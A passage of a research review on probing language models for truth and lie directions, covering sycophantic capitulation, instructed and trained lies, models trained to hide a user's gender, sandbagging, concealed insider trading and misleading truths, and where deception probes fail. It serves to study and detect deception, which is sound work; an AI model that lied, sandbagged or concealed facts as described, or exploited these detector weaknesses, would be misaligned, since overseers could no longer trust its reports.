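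The instructed directions are similar, so they can't come from the wording of any one instruction. The similarity is also evidence against the probes merely detecting the next word, because the model is told to answer "True" or "False" in one prompt and "Yes" or "No" in another. But the model is always told to give a verdict and is about to give one at the end of the prompt, so the similarity could come from that. Testing a fourth way of requesting a verdict would not rule this out.

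An experiment by Marks and Tegmark supports this interpretation. They used prompts that end with "This statement is:" and looked for activations that influence the model's answer. One group was at the end of the statement and seemed to store information about the whole sentence. Another was at the end of the prompt and directly encoded the next word, "TRUE" or "FALSE". Poulis and colleagues' instructed probes may detect the answer, while their other probes may detect the information stored at the end of the statement. One could test this by taking the activation at the statement's full stop in both versions.

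Asking for a verdict also made some datasets agree more. The probe trained on equations with two operations transferred poorly to simple city statements without the instruction, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. Part of this agreement may come from the instruction itself, because repeating the same request in every example gives all the datasets a common feature. Two research groups that both ask for a verdict could therefore find similar directions mainly because of that request, rather than because of their statements.

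### True, false and neither

In a probe with two classes, true and false, the falsehood direction is the exact opposite of the truth direction, because the average of the true statements minus the average of the false ones is the negative of the reverse subtraction. A dataset with only these two classes therefore cannot show any other relationship between the two directions.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore added a third class of statements that are neither true nor false as far as the model can know. These use invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The datasets cover the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For each class, they trained a probe to separate it from the other two. They report that the 16 models they tested encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically and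 have a third signal distinct from both. They also report that common linear probes do not provide a reliable direction that transfers between datasets, a more pessimistic result than Marks and Tegmark's.

Suppose the average activations are (2, 0, 0) for true statements, (0, 2, 0) for false ones and (0, 0, 2) for statements that are neither. The direction for "is true" is the first average minus the mean of the other two, which gives (2, −1, −1). The direction for "is false", computed the same way, is (−1, 2, −1). Their cosine is −0.5, whereas exact opposites would have a cosine of −1.

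This may account for some of the disagreement between datasets. When a researcher writes false statements about well-known facts, the negative class consists of statements the model can recognize as false. When a model answers a question wrongly, it may have no information either way, so some of its wrong answers may resemble the third class, "neither". In the example, the direction from "false" to "true" is (2, −2, 0) and the direction from "neither" to "true" is (2, 0, −2), which gives a cosine of 0.5. Two researchers could therefore use the same model and the same true statements but get quite different directions because they chose different kinds of untrue statement.

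### What agreement excludes

The transfer from number comparisons to Spanish words makes it very unlikely that topic explains the directions in larger models. Ying and colleagues' results extend this to very different kinds of statement. Agreement between affirmative and negated statements rules out the association between names as an explanation, at least in the later layers of capable models, and transfer from statements to questions is evidence against sentence form. Bao and colleagues also ruled out the probes as the source of the structure. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, probes for statements about animals had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model.

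Datasets that differ in topic, wording and task can still share a property other than truth, and that property could explain why their directions agree. Marks and Tegmark use only simple, uncontroversial statements, so they say they cannot distinguish truth from what people commonly believe. Changing the topic doesn't help if the new facts are equally uncontroversial. Separating truth from common belief requires statements that most people are wrong about.

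Another possibility comes from Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorized individual facts and later learned to separate true from false along a linear direction. This separation helps with prediction because a text that contains one false statement, such as that Paris is in Italy, is more likely to contain another. They report a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

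If large models learn truth directions in this way, the directions might represent how reliable a text is, rather than whether a single sentence is true. They would agree across topics either way, because an unreliable text can be wrong about anything. Bao and colleagues placed five worked examples before each exam question and found that examples with three wrong answers had almost the same effect on the probes as five correct ones. A probe for the reliability of the whole text should have been affected by the wrong answers. However, AUROC would not change if a probe's scores dropped equally for right and wrong exam answers, so their calibration measure, which compares a probe's probabilities with how often it is right, is better evidence. The experiment covered only one model and one exam.

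The most important limitation for honesty is that agreement among these datasets cannot show whether a direction tracks what is false or what the model believes is false. The models Marks and Tegmark tested very likely have correct beliefs about these facts, so a direction for truth and a direction for the model's beliefs would both fit the data, however many topics the datasets cover.

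## False statements and believed falsehoods

To separate what is false from what a model believes is false, researchers need facts that the model gets wrong. If a model consistently names Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false but believed, and "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true but disbelieved. A direction for falsity and a direction for disbelief would rank these two sentences in opposite orders.

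Stable mistakes like this are hard to collect, so datasets about lying tend to start from questions the model answers correctly and then give it a reason to answer differently. Because the resulting lies are mostly both false and disbelieved, comparing them with plain true and false statements usually can't show whether a truth direction tracks falsity or disbelief. The comparison can show whether the direction still works when the model lies, and the direction often fails this test.

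### Giving in to an expert

Ying and colleagues count it as a sycophantic lie when Llama 3.3 70B changes its exam answer after an expert states a different one. For example, the model first chooses A but switches to D when the expert says the answer is D. In the paired honest example, the question and the expert are the same, but the expert says the answer is A, and the model chooses A.

The model agrees with the expert in both replies, so a probe can't separate the classes by detecting agreement. But the expert contradicts the model's original answer only when the model lies. A probe trained on this set could therefore detect that the user has said something the model disbelieves, which is true before the model replies. To rule this out, the honest class would need cases where the expert says D and the model still answers A.

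Probes for the five kinds of truth transfer well between those kinds but fail on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, where Ying and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on the sycophantic set scores above 0.95 on new examples from it, so the activations do separate the two classes.

A difference between falsity and disbelief cannot explain this failure. Ying and colleagues filtered the set in two ways, and the truth probes failed under both. One filter kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, and the other kept answers in which it had more than 50% confidence. Under the first filter, every lie is a wrong answer and every honest reply is a right one, so falsity and disbelief give the same labels.

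If the model has changed its mind, it now believes D, and a perfect probe for its current belief would score both replies alike, with an AUROC of 0.5. Consistent with this, the model gave in on only 8.5% of the questions, and more often when it had been less confident. Some of the changes may also be accidental. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that a hint from the user sometimes changes an answer at random, towards the user's view or away from it. On a question with four options, a random change lands on the expert's choice a third of the time.

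The probes may also fail because the questions are difficult, since truth probes often transfer badly from simple statements to harder ones. A control could settle this by using the same exam questions without any expert, each followed by a right or wrong answer letter. If truth probes failed there too, sycophancy would not be the reason.

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) ask a model a factual question, object to its correct answer ("Are you certain about that?") and record the activation just before it replies. Within each question, they contrast the objections that made the model switch to a wrong answer with those that did not. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the resulting direction predicts the switch with an AUROC of 0.778, and removing it from the activations reduced the switch rate by 4.8 percentage points, or about a quarter.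 In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.710 and removal had no detectable effect. No model with 3 billion parameters or fewer reached the 0.70 threshold they had set. Some models thus have a modest signal for giving in before they have written anything false, and there is no reason to expect a direction built from true and false sentences to contain it.

### A dishonest person who tells the truth

In Ying and colleagues' expectation-inverted set, where the model is told to play a dishonest person, a true statement is labeled a lie and a false one is labeled honest. Von Klinski and colleagues would reverse both labels.

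A probe trained on this set has an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Swapping the two labels in its training data would reverse its direction and raise the AUROC to 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. The same arithmetic changes the AUROC of truth probes tested on the inverted set from 0.55 to 0.45.

| Probe and test data | AUROC with Ying and colleagues' labels | AUROC if true statements count as honest | AUROC expected if true statements count as honest and the prompt changes nothing |
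|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probes, tested on the inverted set | About 0.55 | About 0.45 | Near 1 |
| Inverted-set probe, tested on the five kinds of truth | About 0.28 | About 0.72 | Near 1 |

The definition therefore explains why 0.28 is below 0.5, and nothing else. With the labels exchanged, the inverted set gives a mediocre truth direction rather than an opposite one. The shortfall from 0.72 to nearly 1 comes from the activations, because the prompt changes how true and false statements differ inside the model. The failure of the truth probes on the inverted set is also a fact about the model, since they are close to chance whichever class one calls honest. (Ying and colleagues give 0.55 as a rough figure for both kinds of lying together, so 0.45 is rough too.)

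In the same model, von Klinski and colleagues found a truth direction that still separated true from false answers after a prompt for an untruthful character. They trained a probe on statements about cities and Spanish words, placed in the assistant's turn, and tested it on their persona data. Its AUROC was 0.899 when each answer followed its own prompt and 0.885 when both followed the prompt for a character such as a flat-earther. A probe trained on the same statements without the chat format reached only 0.607, and one trained on instruction pairs fell from 0.862 to 0.438 between the two conditions.

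Together, the two experiments count against the idea that truth probes track the beliefs of whichever character the model is playing. A flat-earther believes the false answers, so such a probe would have scored below 0.5 on von Klinski and colleagues' data, but the best statement probe scored above 0.5. A dishonest person knows the truth, so the probe would have ranked true statements above false ones in the inverted set, but the truth probes ranked neither kind above the other. However, the probes differ in their training data and in the tokens they use, so they may not track the same thing.

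### Base models and chat models

Developers train a base model to continue text, then train it further to answer as an assistant, which produces a chat model. Ying and colleagues compared both versions of five models and found that truth probes transfer better to sycophantic lies in the base version. For Llama 70B and Llama 8B, probes trained on factual, definitional, logical and fictional truth score 0.74 on these lies in both base models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat models.

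They suggest that this change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but the comparison shows only that the two changes occur together. Further training might also make a model more likely to update its beliefs based on what a user says. More of its switches would then reflect real changes in belief, and transfer would fall even if the model represented truth the same way as before.

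Most of the truth probes' shortfall on the sycophantic set is already present in the base model. A probe trained on that set scores above 0.95, so in Llama 70B the truth probes fall short by at least 0.21 in the base model. The gap is another 0.12 wider in the chat model.

### One probe for every dataset

When Ying and colleagues train one probe on all their datasets together, including the sycophantic and inverted sets, it does about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. This is their main evidence for a general truth direction.

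One direction can rank true statements above false ones in ordinary text and below them after the dishonest-person prompt. In a two-dimensional example, suppose true statements differ from false ones by (2, 1) in ordinary text and by (1, 2) after the prompt. These differences are similar, with a cosine of 0.8. The inverted set reverses the labels, so its difference between "honest" and "lie" is (−1, −2). The direction (1, −1) gives 2 − 1 = 1 on the ordinary text and −1 + 2 = 1 on the inverted set, so it puts the "honest" class higher in both. It does this by using what differs between the two contexts and cancelling most of what they share.

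This is possible for almost any collection of labels. Let $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_k$ be the differences between the class averages in $k$ datasets. If none of them is a combination of the others, the equations

$$w^{\top}\delta_1 = 1, \quad \dots, \quad w^{\top}\delta_k = 1$$

have a solution $w$, because there are far more dimensions than equations. Reversing the labels of any dataset only changes the sign of its $\delta$, and the equations still have a solution. A high AUROC also requires that scores vary little within each class, which is a real restriction. But a good joint probe mainly shows that each dataset can be separated in a way that does not interfere with the others.

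Joint training is therefore not triangulation, because it fits one probe to all the labels at once and leaves no second result to compare it with. Hacking's two photographs were separate, so their dots could have failed to match. Ying and colleagues use cross-validation to test the joint probe on new examples from the same datasets, which guards against memorizing the training examples but does not add an independent estimate. The separately trained probes could have agreed, but on the sycophantic and inverted sets they did not.

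Ying and colleagues remove directions step by step, from general to specific, using a method they call Stratified INLP (iterative nullspace projection). The first general direction correctly classifies 85% of the logical statements and 100% of the insider-trading examples, in which a model lies about a trade it has made. The order of the steps partly determines what counts as general, because the pooled probes are fitted first and the single-domain probes are fitted to the information that remains.

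### Predicting and steering

If a direction is part of how a model produces true answers, adding it to the activations should make true answers more likely. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama 8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

$$\log P(\text{correct answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

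before and after adding a multiple of a direction at layer 15. Across 14 directions specific to one domain, the difference rose by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. With the general direction, it fell by 0.07, or about 7%.

The effects grew with the model's confidence. When the model strongly preferred the correct answer, specific directions raised the difference by about 0.10 and the general one lowered it by about 0.11. When it preferred the wrong answer, the difference hardly changed, so the specific directions strengthened existing correct preferences but did not correct mistakes.

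Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which has little to do with these questions, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The second is that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and only those specific directions affect the model's output. Both explanations are consistent with a joint probe being a good compromise between datasets but not something the model uses. But factual recall is an odd test for a direction that is supposed to cover lying, and effects this small are weak evidence for either explanation.

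### Lies and honest denials in the same words

The reply "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) use such denials to find out what lie detectors respond to. Their examples come from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest replies that Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. Four open models generated the replies in its main datasets. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief.

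*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes several of the settings. In "instructed deception", a model follows an instruction to deceive and wrongly answers a question that it otherwise answers correctly. In "harm-pressure choice", it picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In the "convincing game", it claims the opposite of how it normally describes itself. In the "harm-pressure knowledge report", a user states a harmful intention, and the model denies knowing an answer it knows.

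Probes have performed worst on the knowledge report. At layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on instruction pairs has an AUROC of 0.95 on instructed deception but 0.12 on the knowledge report. At layer 40, a probe trained in the same way reaches 0.936 on the knowledge report, but the AUROC on insider trading falls from 0.93 at layer 20 to 0.338. Instruction pairs and lies about knowledge would therefore appear to give opposite directions if only layer 20 were tested, but matching directions if only layer 40 were.

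Even the AUROC of 0.936 is unimpressive, because checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives 0.916. This check works because nearly all the lies in the knowledge report are denials and most honest replies are not. Random directions can reach 0.926.

Al Zami and colleagues compare two directions that they build without labelled lies. For the persona direction, the model plays deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They average its activations for each character and subtract the honest average from the deceptive one. They started from an earlier method that used eight deceptive and seven honest characters and also failed on the knowledge report at layer 20. To this set they added four characters who deny what they know and six honest counterparts, some of whom do not know the answer and say so.

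The knowledge direction involves no characters. It uses 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as unrecorded details of real places. After every question, the researchers write the same denial into the model's reply. If $\bar h_{\text{knows}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{cannot}}$ are the average activations over these denials, the direction is

$$\theta_{\text{know}} = \bar h_{\text{knows}} - \bar h_{\text{cannot}}.$$

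The replies are worded the same in both groups, so their wording cancels out in the contrast. Differences in question wording remain, and a text classifier can correctly identify a question's group 95% of the time.

Across the full knowledge report, the two directions seem to agree. At the middle layer of Llama, the persona direction has an AUROC of 0.912 and the knowledge direction 0.865. Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the 78 lies and 112 honest denials that read exactly "I do not know the answer." They ran similar tests on the other three models and compared each result with 1,000 random directions.

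| Model | Upper edge for random directions | Best of the three main persona directions | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.584 | 0.550 | 0.602 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.840 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.585 |

The upper edge is the AUROC that 97.5% of random directions score below. With 190 replies, sampling error alone would put it at about 0.58 for Llama. The actual edge is higher, presumably because the lies and the honest denials follow different questions, and the activations vary a lot with the question.

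With the words held constant, the persona directions do no better than good random directions on Llama and Qwen, where most of their apparent success came from detecting denials. On Mistral, the earlier persona direction, without the ten new characters, does better than good random directions. The knowledge direction does better than them clearly on Mistral, fairly clearly on Llama and barely on Qwen. It does not on Gemma, but that test has only 34 lies and matches only the opening sentence of the reply.

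This is consistent with the knowledge direction tracking what the model knows, but other explanations remain. The direction comes from questions nobody can answer, while the honest denials in the test are about answerable questions whose answers the model doesn't know. An ordinary probe trained on instruction pairs also reached 0.779 on Llama's identical denials, statistically indistinguishable from the knowledge direction's 0.793.

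Whether a model is lying about its knowledge also depends on both what it says and what it knows. Suppose one feature is 1 when the model denies knowing the answer and 0 when it claims to know it, and another is 1 when the model knows the answer and 0 when it does not. Their sum is 2 for a false denial and 1 for either kind of honest reply, so it detects false denials. But a false claim to know the answer scores 0, lower than both honest replies. No other weights solve the problem. With weights $a$ and $b$, a false denial scores $a + b$, a false claim 0, an honest denial $a$ and an honest claim $b$. For both lies to score above both honest replies, $a$ and $b$ would both have to be negative and yet have a sum larger than either, which is impossible. A linear probe can therefore detect both kinds of lie only if the model itself computes whether its words match its knowledge.

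Al Zami and colleagues added the scores from their two directions. The sum had an average AUROC of 0.906 over Llama's five datasets, barely higher than the 0.899 for the persona direction alone.

The persona direction transfers between kinds of lie better than ordinary probes. On Llama, its average AUROC was 0.916, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others. It was also ahead by 0.094 on Mistral and 0.175 on Gemma. But without the knowledge report, the best direction on Llama came from contrasting sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer, with blunt ones, such as a critic. It reached 0.936 even though none of its characters was a deceiver. A direction that contrasts people's manner can therefore agree with many datasets of lies.

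As a stricter test, the researchers built contrasts from randomly chosen characters. The persona direction transferred better than the directions from these contrasts, so not every pair of groups works equally well. However, the improvement from the ten added characters was within the range that random additions produced.

The persona direction failed on Qwen, averaging 0.453 against 0.559 for the ordinary probes. It still reached only 0.469 after a new prompt raised the share of replies in which Qwen stayed fully in character from 28% to 69%, although the low share had looked like the reason for the failure. The knowledge direction failed on Gemma, where it usually ranked honest replies above lies in instructed deception (AUROC 0.277). When Al Zami and colleagues entered the combined detector in an external competition, it averaged 0.657 on the eight datasets they could use, which would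 have placed it 16th of 30. At cut-offs that wrongly flagged 1% of honest replies, none of six detectors caught half of the lies on any model.

Pooling more data did not help either. When they extended the role-play from 30 to 150 questions in ten families, a direction built from all 150 averaged 0.881 on Llama, while the best single family gave 0.911. Ying and colleagues' success with joint training therefore does not extend to every kind of contrast.

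### Models with verified beliefs

Two datasets in Liars' Bench come from model organisms, which here are models that the researchers trained to lie. In one of these datasets, Gender-Secret, the model is supposed to know the user's gender and deny it. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt a knowledge direction inside the Llama version of this model, where it had an AUROC of 0.861, slightly above the 0.824 for random directions. In the Mistral version, the AUROC was only 0.440. These figures concern lying only if the trained models hold the belief they deny.

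Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, doubt that models trained to say false things are usually lying. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words as a reflex with no belief behind them. In seven families of existing model organisms, they found little evidence that the models believed their answers were false. They therefore trained 13 new models that reason in writing before they answer, and kept only the replies in which the reasoning shows the belief that the answer hides. For example, a model reasons that the user is female and then answers that it has no information about the user's gender.

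Such reasoning might be a learned habit, since the training data included it. Cooney and colleagues tested this with tasks that require the belief but don't mention it, such as a French translation that depends on the user's gender. Models built on one base model used the intended gender in 60% of cases, and those built on the other did so in 78%. A Gender-Secret model from Liars' Bench did so in 49%.

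Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the method is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so the dataset can contain only lies that some method has detected. This favours detectors that read the written reasoning. A second language model that judged the whole transcript, including the reasoning, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.82.

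The other three detectors do not take the reasoning as input. One is a probe trained on instruction pairs. Another, the Did-You-Lie probe, uses the model's activation at its answer when asked whether it lied. Von Klinski and colleagues found that this probe often tracks compliance rather than truth. The last detector uses the model's yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions. Cooney and colleagues retrained each detector for every model.

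| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

By balanced accuracy, the instruction-pair probe is close to useless on trained lies. But its AUROC is 0.75, the same as the Did-You-Lie probe's, so a cut-off that no longer fits causes much of the drop. AUROC matters more for judging whether directions coincide, and it indicates partial agreement between prompted and trained lying.

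The two columns differ in more than training. The instruction-pair probe also did badly when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to make ordinary models hide the user's gender, so it apparently transfers poorly to this kind of secret, whether a prompt or training produced it. The Did-You-Lie probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so its decline on the trained models is more likely to come from the training.

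### Detectors that are not directions

Hopkins and colleagues' study suggests that the restriction to a single linear direction does not explain all these failures, because their detectors could use the whole network. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings, including factual lies under pressure, sycophancy, invented explanations and sandbagging, in which a model pretends to be less capable than it is. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on these examples to read a transcript and answer whether it contains a lie.

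Training on half of the kinds of lie raised the AUROC on those kinds from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, it stayed at about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without any training. Combining more datasets did not help, although Liu and colleagues found that it helped for true and false answers. Whether a detector transferred depended on surface features of the task. A detector trained on a model denying its ability in one task also worked when a model deliberately played chess badly, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

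Label errors may explain some of this. A stronger model reviewed the labels with full information about each example and changed about a quarter of them. It changed 46% of the labels for "self-sycophancy", where a model treats a message differently because the message seems to be its own. A perfect lie detector would score badly against labels with that many errors, but despite the errors, the AUROC on familiar kinds of lie was 0.95.

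Hopkins and colleagues consider three explanations for the failure. First, a model that invents a reason for its answer may have no access to the real cause, in which case it is mistaken about itself rather than lying. Second, some sycophantic answers may be reflexes that involve no decision to mislead. Third, a prompt may change what the model believes. A model playing a company spokesman may hold the spokesman's view of a product recall while it plays him, and a detector trained on such examples would then learn to detect the change of context. This would explain why factual lies and role-play gave incompatible detectors, but a simpler possible explanation is that the transcripts look different.

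## Lying, concealing and misleading

A person can deceive without saying anything false. In *Bronston v. United States*, an examiner asked Bronston whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The examiner then asked whether he had ever had any, and he replied that his company had held one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but it suggested that he had never had a personal Swiss account, and he had. Berger uses the case to argue that a detector of false statements would miss much deception. A direction built from lies might still respond to answers like Bronston's, in which case it tracks something broader than falsity.

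### Models that choose misleading truths

Berger first tested whether models would give such answers. He prepared 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth. When asked what a hippopotamus eats, for example, the honest answer is that it is a herbivore, the lie is that it is a carnivore, and the misleading truth is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. The prompt told the model to deceive, either by lying or without lying, and to choose one of the three answers. Some prompts also included two worked examples. A model choosing at random would pick the requested kind of answer for about 32 of the 97 questions.

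| Model | Misleading truths chosen, no examples | Misleading truths chosen, two examples | Lies chosen, no examples | Lies chosen, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 67 | 65 | 65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50 | 74 | 72 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 | 22 | 30 | 57 |

Given two examples, Llama and Gemma could reliably tell a misleading truth from a lie and from an honest answer. Mistral could not, and usually chose the honest answer when told to deceive without lying. The models only had to choose from a list, which is much easier than inventing a misleading answer, and Berger accepts that their choices may be reflexes triggered by cues in the prompt.

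### Truth probes on the same answers

Berger then trained truth probes on 6,217 true and false statements, leaving out those he had used for the questions. The probes use the outputs of ten attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. He trained one set of probes on bare statements and the other on short dialogues in which each statement was the assistant's reply to a question. He tested each probe on the 97 sets of answers, in the format it was trained on, and counted how many answers it flagged as false.

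| Model and training format | Lies flagged | Misleading truths flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bare statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, dialogues | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, bare statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, dialogues | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, bare statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogues | 65% | 82% | 19% |

With bare statements, the probes flagged lies more often than misleading truths by 30 percentage points on Llama, 36 on Gemma and 23 on Mistral. With dialogues, the gap shrank to 9 points on Llama and 16 on Gemma, and reversed on Mistral. Only Gemma's remaining gap was statistically significant at Berger's 1% threshold.

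On bare statements, these probes flagged about half of the misleading truths and only about a quarter of the honest answers, even though the sentence about African predators isn't misleading without the question about hippos. They must have responded to something else, perhaps unfamiliar facts or unusual wording. Berger wrote all the misleading truths by hand, while some of the honest answers came from the same collection as the probes' training statements.

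In the dialogues, the probes could also use the relation between question and answer. Berger suggests that they may have detected whether a reply was deceptive as well as whether it was false. A simpler explanation is that they detected irrelevant answers, such as a remark about predators in reply to a question about a hippo's diet. Mistral's results favour this explanation. Its dialogue probe classified only 61% of new true and false statements correctly, but it flagged more misleading truths than lies, so it probably responded to how well an answer fits its question. Honest but irrelevant replies, such as those of someone who misheard the question, would test this. If the probes flagged them as often as misleading truths, irrelevance alone could explain the improvement.

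Berger supplied every answer in this second experiment and did not instruct the model to deceive, so the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The results therefore concern text that would mislead a reader. They don't show whether the probes would respond to a model's own decision to mislead.

### The listener's beliefs

Every definition of deception that Berger considers involves someone else having a false belief. He therefore proposes probing separately for what the model represents as true and what it represents the listener as believing. A reply would be deceptive if the model represents it as giving the listener a false belief. He cites Wentao Zhu and colleagues, who found that language models represent the beliefs of other agents.

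In the story about Anna's letter, this test would group Ben's plain lie with his remark about the post office and his accidentally true lie. In all three, he expects Anna to believe that the letter has gone, while he believes it hasn't. The test would exclude the honest mistake, where they would both believe the same thing, and the rehearsal, where Anna knows he is reading a script. A probe for statements the speaker disbelieves would miss the remark about the post office, which Ben believes.

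The proposal has practical difficulties. The listener may have held the false belief already, so researchers would need to compare the representation before and after the reply. Using two probes also adds error. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the comparison is right only $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$ = 82% of the time. The test would also miss lies told without expecting anyone to believe them, such as the student's denial to the dean.

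As with false denials and false claims of knowledge, no single linear direction can detect the mismatch unless the model itself computes it.

A probe for the listener's beliefs could provide unusually independent evidence. Researchers could train it on stories without any deception, such as one about someone who missed a change of plan, so its labels would not depend on anyone's definition of honesty. If this probe and a direction built from lies both gave high scores to the same replies, a confound in the lie dataset would be a less plausible explanation for their agreement.

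### Insider trading and deliberate underperformance

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, set out to detect strategic deception. In 2025 they trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with two datasets, the instruction pairs and the role-play scenes. They tested whether the probes could detect the model concealing insider trading or sandbagging on a safety evaluation. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the instruction-pair probe had AUROCs above 0.96 in these tests. Bajwa and Poesio report that the same probe also reached 0.964 on role-play.

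These results are impressive for a probe trained on simple facts, but they don't show that it detects deception that involves no false statements. A model that deliberately fails an exam gives false answers, and one that hides an insider tip will often have to lie about why it traded. A direction that tracks only lying could therefore do well on both tests.

Later results are weaker. Bajwa and Poesio's best instruction-pair probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.706 on role-play, which they attribute to the smaller model. However, an independent researcher's probe, trained on role-play itself in the same model, reached about 0.94 on held-out role-play examples. This suggests that the smaller model's activations do separate the two classes, although the probe may partly rely on cues specific to the dataset. Avi Parrack and colleagues found that instruction-pair probes often flag harmless fiction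 and role-play, and von Klinski and colleagues found further failures when they separated truth from its usual confounds.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tests falsification alongside concealment and equivocation, which need no false statement. Its probes use the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processes records of what another model, Gemini, did as an agent. The falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, and a combined detector for all three behaviours had 0.943. But falsification makes up most of the positive examples, so the combined figure could be high even if the detector is poor at detecting the other two behaviours. If falsification made up 90% of the positive examples and the combined detector also ranked it at 0.979, the AUROC for concealment and equivocation would be only $(0.943 - 0.9 \times 0.979)/0.1$, or about 0.62. With a share of 80%, it would be about 0.80.

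Even the falsification probe would be a weak detector of deception. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive records at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1%.

### Two thousand probes

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues asked which choices matter most when building a deception probe. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the factual statements, the layer and the rule for choosing tokens, and tested the probes on 150 examples from three deception datasets. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the token rule. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

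The same statements appear in both classes and largely cancel out, so changing them should matter little, while changing the instruction changes the contrast itself. The conclusion that the probes detect deceptive intent and not the content of statements therefore doesn't follow.

The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. If switching between two prompts moves the AUROC from 0.6 to 0.8, while switching between two layers moves it by only 0.02, the prompt explains 99% of the variance. The prompt's share would be smaller if the comparison included a layer too early for any probe to work. Natarajan and colleagues tried three layers, whereas their prompts ranged from white lies to forgery.

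Sixteen of the instruction pairs come from a taxonomy of deception published in 1991, with one pair for each type. On ten test datasets, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' original pair averaged 0.689, and the best single pair, chosen using separate examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best taxonomy pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues argue from this that deception is heterogeneous and that developers should match a probe to the kind of deception they are worried about.

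Some of the increase to 0.797 is luck, because each winning probe was chosen on the same data used to score it. One dataset has only 27 honest and 27 deceptive examples, so a useless probe's AUROC there has a standard error of about 0.08. The best of sixteen independent useless probes would reach about 0.64 on average. The real probes are correlated, so luck adds less to their scores.

Two further tests suggest that the result is not due to luck alone. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. The researchers also generated a new dataset for each type of deception. The matching probe ranked among the top three on 8 of the 16 datasets, compared with 3 expected from random ranking, and it beat the original probe on 12.

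These results could also arise if the instruction pairs carry different confounds. In the evasion pairs, the honest instruction is to answer directly and concisely, and the dishonest one is to answer indirectly. In the bluffing pairs, the honest instruction is to admit uncertainty, and the dishonest one is to sound certain. The evasion direction should therefore contain some directness, and the bluffing direction some confidence. The new test datasets use different wording to elicit the same behaviours, so a probe for indirectness would still do well on evasion. Splitting a dataset in half doesn't rule out this explanation, because both halves contain the same confound.

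The largest improvement supports this alternative. It came on questions from MASK, a benchmark that gives a model a reason to lie, where the original probe had an AUROC of 0.374 and the best taxonomy probe had 0.697. In one example, the model plays a spokesman for Boeing, and the original probe flags its truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that this probe may respond to the model telling the truth when its role calls for a lie, while the probe for overt lies may respond more to correctness. If so, a confound lowered the original probe's score on this dataset, and a probe that avoided it would do better even without a special direction for this type of deception.

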